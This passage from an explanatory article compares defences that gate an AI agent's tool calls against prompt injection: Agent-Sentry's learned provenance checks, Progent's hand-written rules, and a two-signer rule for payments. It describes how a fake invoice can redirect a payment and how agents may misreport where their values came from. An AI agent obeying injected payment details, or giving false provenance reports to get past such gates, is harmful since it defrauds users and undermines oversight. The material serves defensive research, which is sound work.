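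*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) learns what is normal from an agent's earlier runs instead of matching text alone. It records whether each argument in a call came from the user, a trusted tool or an untrusted one. A classifier then compares the pattern with past runs and allows the call, blocks it or leaves it undecided. The system checks undecided calls against a list of known values from trusted sources. If a call is still undecided, a language model compares it with the user's request.

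On the researchers' own benchmark of 5,380 runs, Agent-Sentry stopped 96.8% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. It refused harmless runs more often on GitHub (8.2%) and in shopping (6.3%), where agents often need values from issues or product pages that outsiders can write.

The same system did worse on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn that were not in its training data. It stopped 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. In many of these tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, so the account number legitimately comes from an untrusted source. The paper's headline figures for these benchmarks, 94.3% of attacks stopped and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed, come from a version with simpler rules, which the researchers fitted and tested on the same runs. On runs not used for fitting, that version stopped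 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs.

Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their final check will not reliably stop a fake invoice that looks genuine except for the account number. Monday's email is an attack of this kind. Agent-Sentry also relies on the model to report where it got each value. The software compares these reports with the texts the agent has read, which catches only some false reports. As with CapLite, the false account number would also get through if the software treated the clerk agent as a trusted source.

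### Who writes the policy

One objection to all these gates is that they only move the decision about what to trust from the model to whoever writes the policy. That person has to decide which signers, sources and values are sufficient, and if they choose wrongly, the gate will still enforce the policy as written.

The policy in the four-agent pipeline was effective because it matched the researchers' view of which tasks were unsafe. AGATE's authority check was less effective when the operator approved tools broadly, which operators will be tempted to do if the gate keeps interrupting legitimate work.

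Sequeira and Iqbal add that hand-written policies are hard to maintain because each agent needs its own. They give the example of an email address that is the right recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others. A fixed list must either allow it in every task or block it in every task. In their tests, the rule-based system Progent stopped 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs. Learning from past runs avoids writing the rules by hand, but the policy then depends on the agent's history, in which a supplier's first change of bank account will look unusual even if it is genuine.

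Moving the decision still helps if it moves somewhere the attacker cannot reach. A person can write a policy before any hostile email arrives, colleagues can review it, and a persuasive message cannot change it. This advantage disappears if a model derives the policy from text an outsider has influenced, as happened when Progent took its permissions from a compacted summary.

A policy can also be much simpler than the judgment it replaces. The office can require that every transfer go to an account on file, and that two employees sign any change to that file after one of them has called the supplier on its existing phone number. Applying this rule doesn't require recognizing fraudulent emails. The signed record would name the supplier, the new account and the date, and the gate would compare it with the transfer. The gate would not accept either agent's signature. The clerk agent could still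 report a new account number, but its message would only prompt an employee to call the supplier.

Rules like this suit payments because the action is familiar and the important argument is easy to identify. They are harder to write for an agent that browses the web or edits code, because nobody can list every acceptable value in advance. The office's rule also depends on the two signers checking separately. If the second employee signs because the first one has, the gate will count two approvals that rest on a single phone call.
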